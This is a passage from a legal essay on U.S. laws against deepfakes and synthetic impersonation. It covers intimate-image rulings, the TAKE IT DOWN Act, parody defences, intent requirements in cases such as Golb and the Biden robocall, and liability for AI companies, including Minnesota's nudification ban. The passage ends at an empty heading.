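All four laws also required the defendant to share the image knowingly or intentionally. The Texas statute specified no mental state about consent, so the judges read one into it to uphold it. Their opinion is unpublished, so it carries less weight as precedent. The Texas Court of Appeals (2023) later confirmed that the statute had not required an intent to harm.

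None of the courts declared these images unprotected. Vermont's judges considered them "a strong candidate" for a new unprotected category but left that decision to the US Supreme Court. Minnesota won in *Casillas* because its law survived strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office therefore overstates the ruling when it cites *Casillas* to show that such images are "constitutionally unprotected".

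The states had much better evidence of injury than California and Hawaii had for their election laws. The Minnesota Supreme Court described victims who lost their jobs, developed post-traumatic stress disorder or killed themselves. The images also had nothing to do with public affairs, and the US Supreme Court gives less protection to speech on purely private matters. Minnesota's law defined the nudity and sexual acts it covered and exempted images of public interest. It was also easy to comply with, because speakers could, in the judges' words, "simply ask permission."

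The option of counterspeech helped to defeat the election laws, but victims of these images "cannot counterspeak their way out," the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals wrote. The Illinois Supreme Court said that damages are a poor remedy because many perpetrators cannot pay and a lawsuit may draw more attention to the images.

The Illinois majority applied intermediate scrutiny partly because it considered the state's law content-neutral, reasoning that the law depended on how someone obtained and shared an image, not on what the image showed. Justice Garman's dissent is more convincing on this point. Sharing an unflattering picture of a clothed person would not have been a crime, so a court had to look at the picture to know whether the law applied.

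Austin asked the US Supreme Court to require specific intent to cause harm. She objected in *Austin v. Illinois, Reply Brief for Petitioner* that the law would have made her a criminal even if she had shown the pictures only to her mother, a therapist or a member of the clergy. The Court declined to hear the case in 2020, so the question remains open.

### The argument for covering fabricated images

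A state that wants to extend these rulings to deepfakes can argue as follows:

1. The government has a compelling interest in protecting people from sexual exposure to which they did not consent.
2. That interest depends on what the exposure does to the victim, not on whether the image is authentic.
3. A realistic fabricated image does much the same to its victim as a real one.
4. A law on fabricated images can be as narrow as the laws on real ones.
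5. No less restrictive remedy would work about as well.

If all five premises are true, a carefully written law should survive strict scrutiny. The four rulings directly support the first premise. The fifth is also strong, because a correction or label does not make people forget what they have seen, and suing the maker is no easier. A legislature can satisfy the fourth by covering only realistic images of identifiable people that were published deliberately and without consent.

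The second and third premises are more controversial because a fabricated image does not disclose a private fact. The Vermont judges compared intimate images to medical and bank records, which the law also forbids people to disclose. But someone who makes a fake nude usually does not know what the woman looks like undressed. If disclosure is the only wrong, he has merely published a falsehood, which *Alvarez* may protect and an honest label corrects.

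This objection weakens the argument for intermediate scrutiny. Someone who starts with a public profile picture has not broken a confidence, so a state cannot rely on how he obtained it. But disclosure does not fully explain the injury even when the image is real. If Casillas had sent the same video to the same 44 people a second time, they would have learned nothing new, yet he would have hurt his former girlfriend again. The Illinois judges quoted the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who says the wrong lies in "exposing a person's body against her will". A realistic fake puts its subject on sexual display in much the same way, and she can hardly prove that the body is not hers without discussing her real one in public.

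In one respect, the victim of a deepfake has a stronger case than someone whose real intimate pictures were shared, because the victim of a deepfake may never have taken or sent such a picture. Justice Skoglund, dissenting in *VanBuren*, did not think the state should protect people "from their own folly" in sending intimate pictures. The prosecution of VanBuren eventually failed because the state could not show that the woman who sent the pictures had good reason to expect the recipient to keep them private.

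The state still has to show how much harm fabricated images do, because the four courts relied on evidence about real ones. It should also avoid claiming a general power to protect dignity, since Jerry Falwell lost his case against Hustler even though its parody was an affront to his dignity. The precedents support a law against realistic sexual images much better than a law against humiliation.

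### Rulings on AI-made images

Recent rulings on AI-made sexual images have mostly addressed other questions. In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled in the case of a young teenager accused of using AI to make three classmates appear nude. It held that the state's child-pornography law had not covered such images until legislators recently amended it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025). The court was interpreting the statute, not the Constitution. Other states with older laws may have the same gap.

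In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a possession charge against Steven Anderegg, who had used an image generator to make realistic sexual images of minors (Illinois State Bar Association, *U.S. v. Anderegg*, 2026). Techlicious explains that the decision does not cover the charges of producing and distributing images or sending one to a minor. The decision gives little help to someone who publishes a sexual deepfake of a real person.

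A judge has also refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which the AI company xAI is challenging, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, including both real images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is a computer-made or altered intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one.

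If the person in the forgery is an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

A publisher who only wanted to amuse his friends can be guilty if he knowingly published the image and it caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

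For the offence involving minors, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They don't have to prove anything about consent or public concern. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Images that already count as child pornography under federal law remain subject to harsher statutes.

The Act also punishes threats to publish a forgery, with up to 18 months in prison if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. A criminal complaint described in Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* alleges that a man named Strahler texted a woman threatening to circulate an image to her friends, family and co-workers unless she sent him a picture of her breasts within an hour. A threat like this can frighten a victim even if she knows the image is fake. Strahler also allegedly uploaded 23 AI-generated images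 of another woman and her mother to an adult website.

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025. But the Act does not expressly let victims sue. A 2022 federal law allows lawsuits over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

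The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent in January 2026 and sent to the House, would fill this gap. It would let victims of sexual forgeries sue in federal court for fixed damages of $150,000, or more in cases linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Labeling a realistic forgery as fake would not exempt it.

### The 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave websites and apps that mainly host users' content until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. This requirement does not cover email. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

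Fast removal is valuable because people can copy an image thousands of times before a court holds its first hearing. But the process also makes it easy to suppress lawful speech. A platform risks an FTC penalty if it wrongly keeps an image, but it is immune from suit if it removes lawful material in good faith because the material appears to violate the Act. Most companies will probably delete the post when they have two days to judge a doubtful complaint.

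The text makes this worse because it creates no procedure for the person who posted the image to object and no specific penalty for false complaints. The removal duty also lacks the public-concern and harm elements of the criminal offence, and does not expressly require that a fabricated image be realistic. A politician might therefore use it to demand the removal of a crude cartoon that could not be prosecuted. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

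Congress could fix much of this without slowing removal by letting posters appeal afterwards, limiting the removal duty to real images and realistic forgeries, and penalising people who knowingly file false complaints. A satirist's work might still be offline for two or three days, but that is less harmful than leaving a sexual deepfake online while the complaint is disputed.

### Obscene jokes about politicians

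Cartoonists have long drawn rulers naked, and sexual humiliation can be political comment. In July 2025 an episode of *South Park* ended with a realistic fake of Trump undressing in a desert, after which his penis, which had eyes, endorsed him. No reasonable viewer would have taken the whole scene for an authentic recording, so the federal crime should not apply.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office went further and oversimplified by arguing that a law limited to realistic nudity "necessarily excludes parody and satire". A picture can show a convincing naked body in a scene that nobody believes, so it may still be parody.

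Suppose an artist posts a realistic video of a senator having sex with an oil executive on the day the senator votes for more drilling. Viewers understand the metaphor, and the vote is a matter of public concern. But the Act's test is whether "what is depicted" is a matter of public concern, not whether the publisher was making a political point, and the video depicts a sexual encounter that never happened.

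Publishers can make a stronger public-interest argument for real intimate images than for fabricated ones. In 2021 a California judge dismissed former congresswoman Katie Hill's claim against the Daily Mail over intimate photographs, reasoning that they bore on her fitness for office. That reasoning would not apply to a fabricated photograph, which would not show anything she had done.

The artist could cite *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who wore a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft". The Court recognised that politer words would not have had the same emotional force, and a video of the senator and the executive shaking hands would likewise be less shocking than the artist's. But Cohen did not use another person's body to make his point. If a political message were always enough to protect a sexual deepfake, anyone could protect one of a woman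 in politics by adding a caption about her voting record.

The better rule would forbid realistic fake nudity and sex even when the publisher has a political message, but protect cartoons, obviously unreal bodies and verbal jokes. This would prohibit some genuine satire, but an artist could still draw a senator in bed with an executive. Laws against sexual deepfakes mostly don't cover scatological jokes. For example, a fake video of a senator soiling his trousers during a debate would humiliate him without showing nudity or sex, so he would have to rely on defamation law if people believed it.

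### Deciding case E: the labelled sexual image

In case E, someone publishes a realistic sexual image of the mayor with the word "fake" across it. The government should be able to punish the publisher. The label is a good defense against a claim of deceit, but the injury comes from the sexual display of what looks like her body without her consent. Nothing in the facts connects the image to how she runs the city.

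The precedents are less secure in her case because she holds public office, and the Vermont and Illinois judges emphasised the privacy of people who are not public figures. But voters' legitimate interest in her conduct does not extend to sexual conduct that someone else invented. *Hustler* is not a complete defence either, because an intimate-image law can specify exactly what a picture must show instead of relying on what jurors find outrageous.

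The publisher's best argument under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is that a reasonable person can easily distinguish an image marked "fake" from an authentic one. A prosecutor could answer that a real photograph marked "fake" would look the same. The prosecutor's reading fits the law's purpose better, but judges often interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. A legislature should therefore state expressly, as the DEFIANCE Act does, that a label makes no difference.

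Prosecutors would also have to prove harm or an intent to cause it, and serious distress would count as psychological harm. The mayor could also ask the platform to remove the image within 48 hours. A state prosecution would depend on the wording of the state's statute. A statute that required viewers to be deceived would not cover the image, and one written only for real photographs might not either.

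## What intent requirements can and cannot do

A law on sexual deepfakes can ignore whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone, because these deepfakes injure people even when no one is deceived. A fake confession or a cloned voice on the telephone does most of its damage when people believe it, and parodists usually don't want to be believed. Many legislators have therefore tried to protect satire by making intent part of the offence. Whether this works depends on which intent the law requires.

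### Four things that statutes call intent

Someone who publishes a synthetic impersonation may intend to make and share it, to have people believe it, to injure or defraud someone, or to influence an election. Legislators have written all four kinds of intent into statutes, often in combination. The examples below come from two Texas election laws and New York's criminal impersonation law.

| What the person intends | Example of statutory wording | Whether a parodist intends it too |
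|---|---|---|
| To make or share the item | "knowingly represents in a campaign communication" (Texas, on the source of campaign messages) | Always |
| To have people believe it | "with the intent to deceive, appears to depict a real person" (Texas, on deepfake videos) | Rarely |
| To injure or defraud someone | "with intent to obtain a benefit or to injure or defraud another" (New York) | Not to defraud; "injure" depends on its meaning |
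| To influence an election | "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" (both Texas laws) | Often |

A comedian who clones a mayor's voice does so as deliberately as an impostor does. If she mocks the mayor a week before the election, she probably also hopes the mayor will lose votes. So only an intent to deceive, injure or defraud could distinguish the comedian from the impostor.

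Even a requirement of intent to injure is useful only if it means intent to cause a recognised injury by deceiving people. Hustler wanted to hurt Jerry Falwell, and the Supreme Court protected the magazine anyway. But Hustler hurt him by making readers laugh at him, whereas an impostor hurts people by making others believe something false.

### The argument for intent rules

The case for relying on intent has four premises:

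1. Parodists and impostors have different purposes.
2. A court can find out which purpose a person had.
3. The government may punish people on that basis.
4. The purpose stays attached to the material as it spreads.

Parody and harmful impersonation usually differ in purpose. Christopher Kohls has always said he expected people to recognise the Harris video as a joke, while a scammer who calls a grandmother in her grandson's voice gains nothing unless she believes him.

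But some satirists do want people to believe them for a while. In 2004 a member of the Yes Men, a group of activist pranksters, appeared on BBC television as an invented spokesman for Dow Chemical and announced that the company would compensate victims of the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster. Dow's shares fell before the BBC corrected the report. The prank was a political comment on Dow's refusal to pay, but it would have failed if the BBC had seen through it. A law could protect such pranks by covering only people who meant the false belief to last. Someone who planned to reveal the trick the same day would then be protected, though shareholders who sold in the meantime would still have lost money.

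Some people who post fake videos do not care whether viewers believe them. Someone who posts them for advertising revenue may be equally happy with laughter and outrage. A law that requires a purpose to deceive would not cover that person. A recklessness standard would, but it could also cover most satirists, since anyone who writes for The Onion knows that a few readers will take the joke seriously. Recklessness is a workable standard only if it concerns the risk that reasonable viewers will be deceived, as in the Texas Supreme Court's *Isaacks* decision, rather than the risk that anyone at all will be.

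### The Dead Sea Scrolls emails

The best-known test of an intent rule involved emails sent by Raphael Golb. His father, a professor at the University of Chicago, had an unpopular theory about who wrote the Dead Sea Scrolls. Golb thought museum exhibitions were ignoring the theory, so he began an internet campaign against his father's rivals, sometimes writing in their names.

His main target was Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University (NYU). Golb opened an email account in Schiffman's name and wrote to his students, colleagues and deans. In them, "Schiffman" admitted that he should have credited the elder Golb's work and asked how to counter the charge of plagiarism. An NYU official replied that a dean would investigate. Still posing as Schiffman, Golb forwarded the reply to student newspapers and begged them not to mention it.

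A jury convicted Golb on 30 counts. In *People v Golb* (2014), Judge Abdus-Salaam wrote for New York's highest court that "injure" in the impersonation statute does not cover every injury, however slight, but does include harm to reputation. The court upheld nine of the impersonation convictions because the emails were "more than a prank intended to cause temporary embarrassment or discomfiture". It threw out five others that concerned the mere opening of accounts, which harmed nobody, or an email that only asked a museum curator for her opinion. The court also struck down a harassment law that covered messages sent with intent to annoy. Unlike the impersonation statute, that law did not require an intent to do serious harm.

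Golb then went to the federal courts. According to Patterson Belknap's *Of Dead Sea Scrolls and Criminal Impersonation*, the Second Circuit left the impersonation statute in place but gave him relief on several emails because his intent was "obscure". In one, he posed as a retired Harvard professor and said that a colleague named Bart had put his foot in his mouth. The court thought this "mild and puerile" email might have been meant only to embarrass, and that the jury might have convicted him merely for causing annoyance.

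A court can sometimes determine what an impersonator intended, but only with evidence beyond the text of the message. Golb sent the Schiffman emails to people who could discipline Schiffman, gave no hint that they were a joke, and followed up when the university responded as if they were real. There was much less evidence of this kind for the email about Bart, and judges disagreed about whether that email could support a conviction.

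### Steve Kramer and the Biden robocall

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to likely Democratic voters. A voice like Joe Biden's dismissed a Republican plan as "a bunch of malarkey" and asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election". The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script himself, and a street magician used AI software to turn it into a recording for $150. Kramer also falsified the caller ID so that the calls seemed to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Confused voters called the former chair throughout dinner.

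Kramer testified that he wanted to give the public a wake-up call about AI in politics. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). He had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

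Some of his behaviour fits poorly with the claim that the calls were meant as a wake-up call. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh". He took responsibility only after the magician went public a month later, though someone trying to warn the public would normally explain the warning. But the calls did make national news, and within weeks the FCC confirmed that its limits on artificial voices in telephone calls cover AI clones.

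Even if Kramer's account is true, it does not show that he lacked an intent to deceive. He compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws, but such a demonstration works only if it fools people. He told investigators he chose a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer. His motive may have been to warn the country, but he still wanted voters to think they were listening to Biden.

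State prosecutors, the FCC and a group of voters each took action against him, and they had to establish different things.

| Action against Kramer | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 felony charges of voter suppression | He knowingly tried to stop or deter people from voting, by deceptive means | Acquitted |
| 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate | He falsely represented himself as a candidate | Acquitted |
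| Federal fine over the false caller ID | He knowingly caused it and intended to defraud or cause harm | $6 million |
| Civil claim under the Voting Rights Act | The call was an attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters | Liable |
| Civil claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act | He was responsible for calls to homes in an artificial voice, without consent | Liable |
| Civil claims under New Hampshire election law | The call did not identify its sender, and he knowingly misrepresented its origin | Liable |

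The criminal case went to trial in June 2025, and the state had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Kramer's lawyers focused on the election rather than his state of mind. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. The defence argued that the vote was therefore a meaningless straw poll and that the voter suppression law did not apply to it. It added that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the recording never gave his name. Ramer (2025) noted when the trial opened that jurors had to consider whether the state had held a real primary. The jurors acquitted Kramer without giving reasons, so it is not known whether they believed his account of his motive.

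The FCC had less to prove. Fraud normally requires that someone act on the lie, but the Truth in Caller ID Act requires only an intent to defraud, so the agency did not have to find a voter who stayed home. It inferred Kramer's intent from his actions. He put Biden's catchphrase in the script, chose a number linked to Biden's supporters, and suggested that voting in January would use up a vote needed in November, which he knew, as a veteran consultant, was false. The agency charged him $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because of how serious his conduct was. Kramer never contested the proposed penalty, so his explanation was not tested before the FCC either.

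The League of Women Voters and three voters brought the civil suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that Kramer's acquittal did not prevent the suit, because the plaintiffs relied on different statutes and only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not. Kramer had not appeared, so the magistrate judge treated their allegations as true. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted, but the judge still recommended $7,500 for each, which included triple damages because Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully. The court entered judgment on November 21, 2025, and Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, says that the order also bars Kramer from running similar schemes. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he has refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

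The judgment is therefore weak evidence of how a contested case would end, particularly on the Voting Rights Act. The court assumed without deciding that private citizens may sue under the relevant section. Lawyers also disagree about whether that section requires any intent, and the Protect Democracy Project (2020) argued in a brief in another case that it does not.

The claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act was the simplest because it did not depend on what the voice said, why Kramer wanted people to hear it or whether anyone believed it. A legislature that regulates artificial voices in unsolicited calls can avoid most arguments about parody, because a comedian has many other ways to reach an audience. But such a rule would not cover a fake video on social media.

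### The cost of proving a joke

Even where a court can establish intent, the inquiry may be expensive for an innocent satirist. In a civil suit, discovery allows each side to demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. If the case depends on what a satirist intended, her drafts and private messages become relevant. Suppose she told a friend, "My uncle is going to fall for this." She may have been laughing at her uncle, but the plaintiff's lawyer would read the message to the jury as evidence that she meant to deceive people.

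Judges are also reluctant to decide what someone intended without a trial. They can decide much sooner whether a reasonable viewer would believe a video, often just by watching it in context.

A criminal law has a similar problem, because a satirist may have to wait until trial to explain that she was joking, and until then she depends on the prosecutor's judgement of what she meant. Stewart and Littau cite a 2023 Texas appeals court ruling that the intent elements in one election law "do little, if anything, to narrow" it before prosecutors charge someone.

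Intent rules also reward people who prepare an excuse. A hoaxer can put "satire" in his profile, tell a few friends he is joking, and then post a fake confession meant to fool everyone else. Douglass Mackey told his jury he only wanted to annoy people with his text-to-vote images, and the appeals court never had to decide whether that was true.

A court can judge such a defence by conduct, asking whether the work contains clues that it is not real, who received it, whether its maker hid his role, and what he did when people were taken in. For example, Esquire marked its post about Jerome Corsi's book as satire within 90 minutes, while Anthony Novak deleted comments that exposed his fake police page. A satirist's failure to correct people does not by itself show that she wanted to deceive them, because she may not have seen that they were fooled.

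A judge should first decide whether a reasonable viewer could believe the recording is real, and dismiss the case if not. Only if the case survives should the plaintiff be able to search the maker's messages for evidence of intent. Many states already have anti-SLAPP laws, which let defendants seek early dismissal of weak suits over public speech, and some of those laws pause discovery in the meantime.

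### When a bad intent is enough to punish

Proving that someone meant to deceive does not settle whether the government may punish him. Xavier Alvarez lied about having a Medal of Honor and presumably wanted his audience to believe him, yet six justices voted to strike down the law he had broken. Judge Mendez applied the same principle to California's deepfake law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, holding that an intent to deceive is not enough without a recognised injury.

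An intent to influence an election adds even less, as Texas learned in *Ex parte Stafford*. John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, sent text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign and identified the Republicans in officially nonpartisan local races. FIRE says he aimed to expose the candidates' political leanings. If so, his motives were mixed, because he misled voters about the sender in order to tell them something that may well have been true.

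Prosecutors charged John Morgan Stafford under a law against knowingly attributing a campaign message to "a source other than its true source" with intent to hurt a candidate or affect the election's outcome. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck the law down 8–1 in September 2024. In *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, Judge McClure (2024) reasoned that the intent requirement excluded almost nothing because influencing elections is "the essence of political speech". He thought citizens should not have to depend on "the sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors".

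Presiding Judge Keller (2024) explained in a concurrence why the law endangered parody. A satirist who attributes invented words to a candidate "represents" that the words come from the candidate, and may well hope to affect the vote. The law could even have covered the Federalist Papers, which three of the country's founders signed "Publius" while campaigning for the Constitution. She suggested that the legislature might have avoided the problem by replacing "represents" with something like "assert as fact".

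According to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex Parte* (2023), the state had argued for a narrower reading, under which a person had to intend to affect the election by lying about the source. Judge Yeary (2024) agreed in his dissent. He thought the law was aimed at people who fool voters about who is speaking and did not cover someone who imitates a candidate for "comic effect, ridicule, or mockery".

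Yeary was right to criticise the majority for saying that the law banned anonymous messages, since leaving a message unsigned does not attribute it to anyone else. But Keller had the better argument about parody, because the statute did not mention deceiving voters and Yeary had to read a requirement of fraudulent intent into it.

The majority did not treat the election-intent phrase as enough to invalidate every law that contains it. McClure named another Texas statute with the same phrase as a narrower alternative. That statute is narrower because it punishes a person who "misrepresents" who he is, not because it requires an intent to influence voters. The state's deepfake law requires an intent to deceive as well as an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, so it should be easier to defend than the law in Stafford's case. The ruling did not decide whether the deepfake law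 is constitutional.

Requiring intent to affect an election can even make a law more vulnerable in court. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a ruling against a North Carolina law on "derogatory reports" about candidates. The law applied only to statements intended to affect a candidate's chances, and the court objected that it singled out political speech for punishment while people could still "lie with impunity about businesspeople, celebrities" and others.

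Courts have been more receptive to requirements of intent to harm a particular person. Texas also makes it a crime to use someone's name or persona online without consent if the user intends to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone. State appeals courts upheld this law in *Ex parte Bradshaw* and *State v. Stubbs* in 2016. Applying it to a man who posts a fake dating profile that sends strangers to his former girlfriend's home is easy to defend, but applying it to a parody account would be harder. "Harm" in Texas criminal law can include almost any loss or disadvantage, such as a senator's loss of votes. The judges in *Golb* avoided this difficulty by reading "injure" to exclude embarrassment.

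The Constitution may also require a mental state even when the speech is unprotected. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the state had convicted a man of stalking for sending a singer hundreds of messages, without proving that he knew they were threatening. According to the U.S. Courts summary, the Supreme Court held that the state had to show he had some awareness of how his words would come across, and that recklessness was enough. Justice Kagan worried that people would otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging their audience.

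*Counterman* concerned threats, so it does not set the standard for deepfakes, but its reasoning applies to them because satirists also misjudge their audiences. A state trying to jail someone for a joke that unexpectedly fooled people would struggle to explain why a satirist deserves less protection than a stalker. However, the decision only sets a minimum mental state for punishing threats, which the government could already punish, so it gives the state no new power to punish reckless lies.

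### The 2025 laws in Washington and Pennsylvania

Washington and Pennsylvania passed laws in 2025 that rely mainly on an intent to defraud or injure and are not limited to elections. Washington's House Bill 1205 expanded criminal impersonation to cover people who knowingly distribute a forged digital likeness as genuine, if they intend to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone or have another unlawful purpose. They must also know, or have reason to know, that the likeness is fake. Pennsylvania's Act 35 created the crime of digital forgery, which requires an intent to defraud or injure someone, or knowledge that one is helping someone else do so. Pennsylvania's maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the forgery is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal.

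Much of the protection for parody in Washington's law comes from the words "as genuine", because a comedian who presents a clone as a joke is not passing it off as real. The law's weakest word is "harass", because politicians often call persistent mockery harassment, and New York's highest court struck down a law against messages meant to annoy. One objection to "injure" in Pennsylvania's law is that satirists also want to injure their targets. A court could answer it by requiring an intent to do real harm, as the judges in *Golb* did.

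Both laws clearly apply to someone who clones a voice to steal money. What they add is less clear, since theft by deception was already a crime, though prosecutors may find a forgery easier to prove before any money changes hands. It is also uncertain whether a candidate who loses votes because of a fake counts as injured under these laws. No published appellate ruling appears to have settled what either intent element requires. The older election deepfake laws, passed in Texas and California in 2019, offer little guidance. Stewart and Littau found no reported prosecutions or lawsuits under them in the first four years.

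### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Not every law on synthetic impersonation needs to require intent to deceive. The mattress shop in case D owes the mayor compensation even if it told customers that her voice was an imitation, and the sexual image in case E injures her even with "fake" written across it. A court can also declare that a recording is false without knowing what anyone intended.

The government should have to prove intent to deceive before it jails someone for deceiving people. An honest mistake can do as much damage as a deliberate hoax, but people can avoid committing hoaxes by being honest, while they could avoid all mistakes only by saying much less. For damages, a sensible minimum is recklessness about whether reasonable viewers will be deceived, at least when the recording shows a public figure.

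Intent is also not sufficient. Suppose the person who posted the ostrich song in case B hoped to convince gullible voters that the mayor would replace their buses with birds. He intended to deceive them, but no reasonable listener would believe the song, so a law that punished him would be punishing only his hope of deceiving them. A workable law would also require a convincing recording and an injury that the law recognises. When both are present, proof of intent can separate a hoax from a joke that went wrong.

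### Deciding case C again: the caption disappears

Another problem with the argument for intent rules is that a purpose does not stay attached to the material, as case C shows. The maker of the fake bribe confession captioned the video "parody", and a second person then reposted it without the caption. The maker's harmless purpose does not protect the second person, whose liability depends on his own state of mind.

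Without the caption, a reasonable viewer could easily believe the mayor had confessed to a crime. If the second person took the video from the maker's post, he probably saw the caption and knew the confession was fake. If he left the caption out so that people would believe the video, the mayor should win a defamation case, because she could prove actual malice. The text he posted with the video would be important evidence of his intent. "She finally admits it" would suggest he wanted to deceive people. A laughing emoji, like the one Elon Musk added to the Harris video, would support his claim that he was sharing a joke. He could still be liable if he realised that reasonable viewers might take the video seriously and posted it anyway.

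He might also rely on Section 230, which covers both online services and users who share other people's content. But it should not help him if he removed the "parody" caption from the fake confession himself. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit gave the similar example of a website operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. The operator would lose the protection because he had turned an innocent message into a libel.

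Suppose a third person finds the uncaptioned copy, believes it and passes it on. She has not acted with actual malice, so the mayor cannot recover damages from her, even if a more careful person would have checked. Yeary would have protected such people under the Texas law too, by applying it only to whoever created the false message. That is the right result, because people cannot discuss the news if they must verify every video first.

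An intent requirement may also leave the mayor without a remedy for most of the damage. After a few rounds of sharing, nearly everyone who spreads the video may believe it is real, and the person who removed the caption may be anonymous or have no money. The maker should not have to pay because a stranger removed the caption from his joke. The mayor would then have to rely on remedies that do not depend on anyone's intent, such as a public denial, a correction by the platform or a quick court ruling that the video is fake.

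## Liability of companies whose models make impersonations

Whoever made the fake bribe confession in case C probably used an AI company's video model. A court can ask what he wanted viewers to believe, but the law recognises no intent in the model, and the company that built it had never heard of him or the mayor. The company knows only that some of its millions of users will defraud, defame or humiliate someone with its software, and it cannot identify those users in advance.

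The usual legal mental states, such as purpose and knowledge, are a poor fit for a company whose model makes impersonations. The company does not want anyone to defame a mayor, so it lacks that purpose. It is practically certain that someone will use the model to defame somebody, which looks like knowledge, but a telephone company is just as certain that some of its customers will use its service for fraud.

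### Objective standards for software

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents whom people employ to do risky work. The law often judges people by an objective standard, which compares their conduct with a reasonable person's and ignores what they were thinking, and Ayres and Balkin would judge AI the same way. A court could presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or it could ask whether the people who designed and deployed it took reasonable care. Either way, any liability would fall on the people and companies behind the program.

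The proposal would stop companies from avoiding liability by replacing employees with software. If a reporter invents a story that the mayor took a bribe, his newspaper is liable because he knew the story was false. If the newspaper instead publishes an AI-written story that nobody there has read, nobody knew it was false, so without the proposal the newspaper could avoid liability.

One constitutional objection is that reasonable care is a negligence standard, which *New York Times v. Sullivan* rules out when a public official sues for defamation. Ayres and Balkin could reply that the rule is meant to keep people from staying silent for fear of making a mistake, and that a program has no such fear. But the company that makes the program does, and it could have the program refuse to discuss or depict officials at all. The proposal is therefore easier to apply when the victim is a private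 person.

Reasonable care is also hard to define for a tool that makes both parodies and hoaxes. A stricter filter blocks more of both. At trial, the jury would hear from the victim of a hoax that got through but would not see the parodies the filter had blocked. The company also often cannot tell a parody from a hoax, because the same video may be lawful with a caption and defamatory without one.

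### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota went further than Ayres and Balkin by requiring no fault. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force from August 1, 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or video. An altered image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

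The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The statute does not mention the company's knowledge, its precautions or the consent of the person depicted. It exempts only services that require a user's "technical skill", so Adobe is not liable when someone paints a fake nude by hand in Photoshop.

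Three women who testified for the Minnesota bill had been targets of the same man. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), one of them, Jessica Guistolise, had trusted him for more than 20 years. He took a family photograph from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic pictures and videos, and he did the same to over 80 other women. Of the other two who testified, Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act criminalizes publishing such images, so it would not punish a man who made them and kept them to himself. Of the 198 Minnesota legislators who voted on the bill, 197 supported it.

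### xAI's objections and the state's answers

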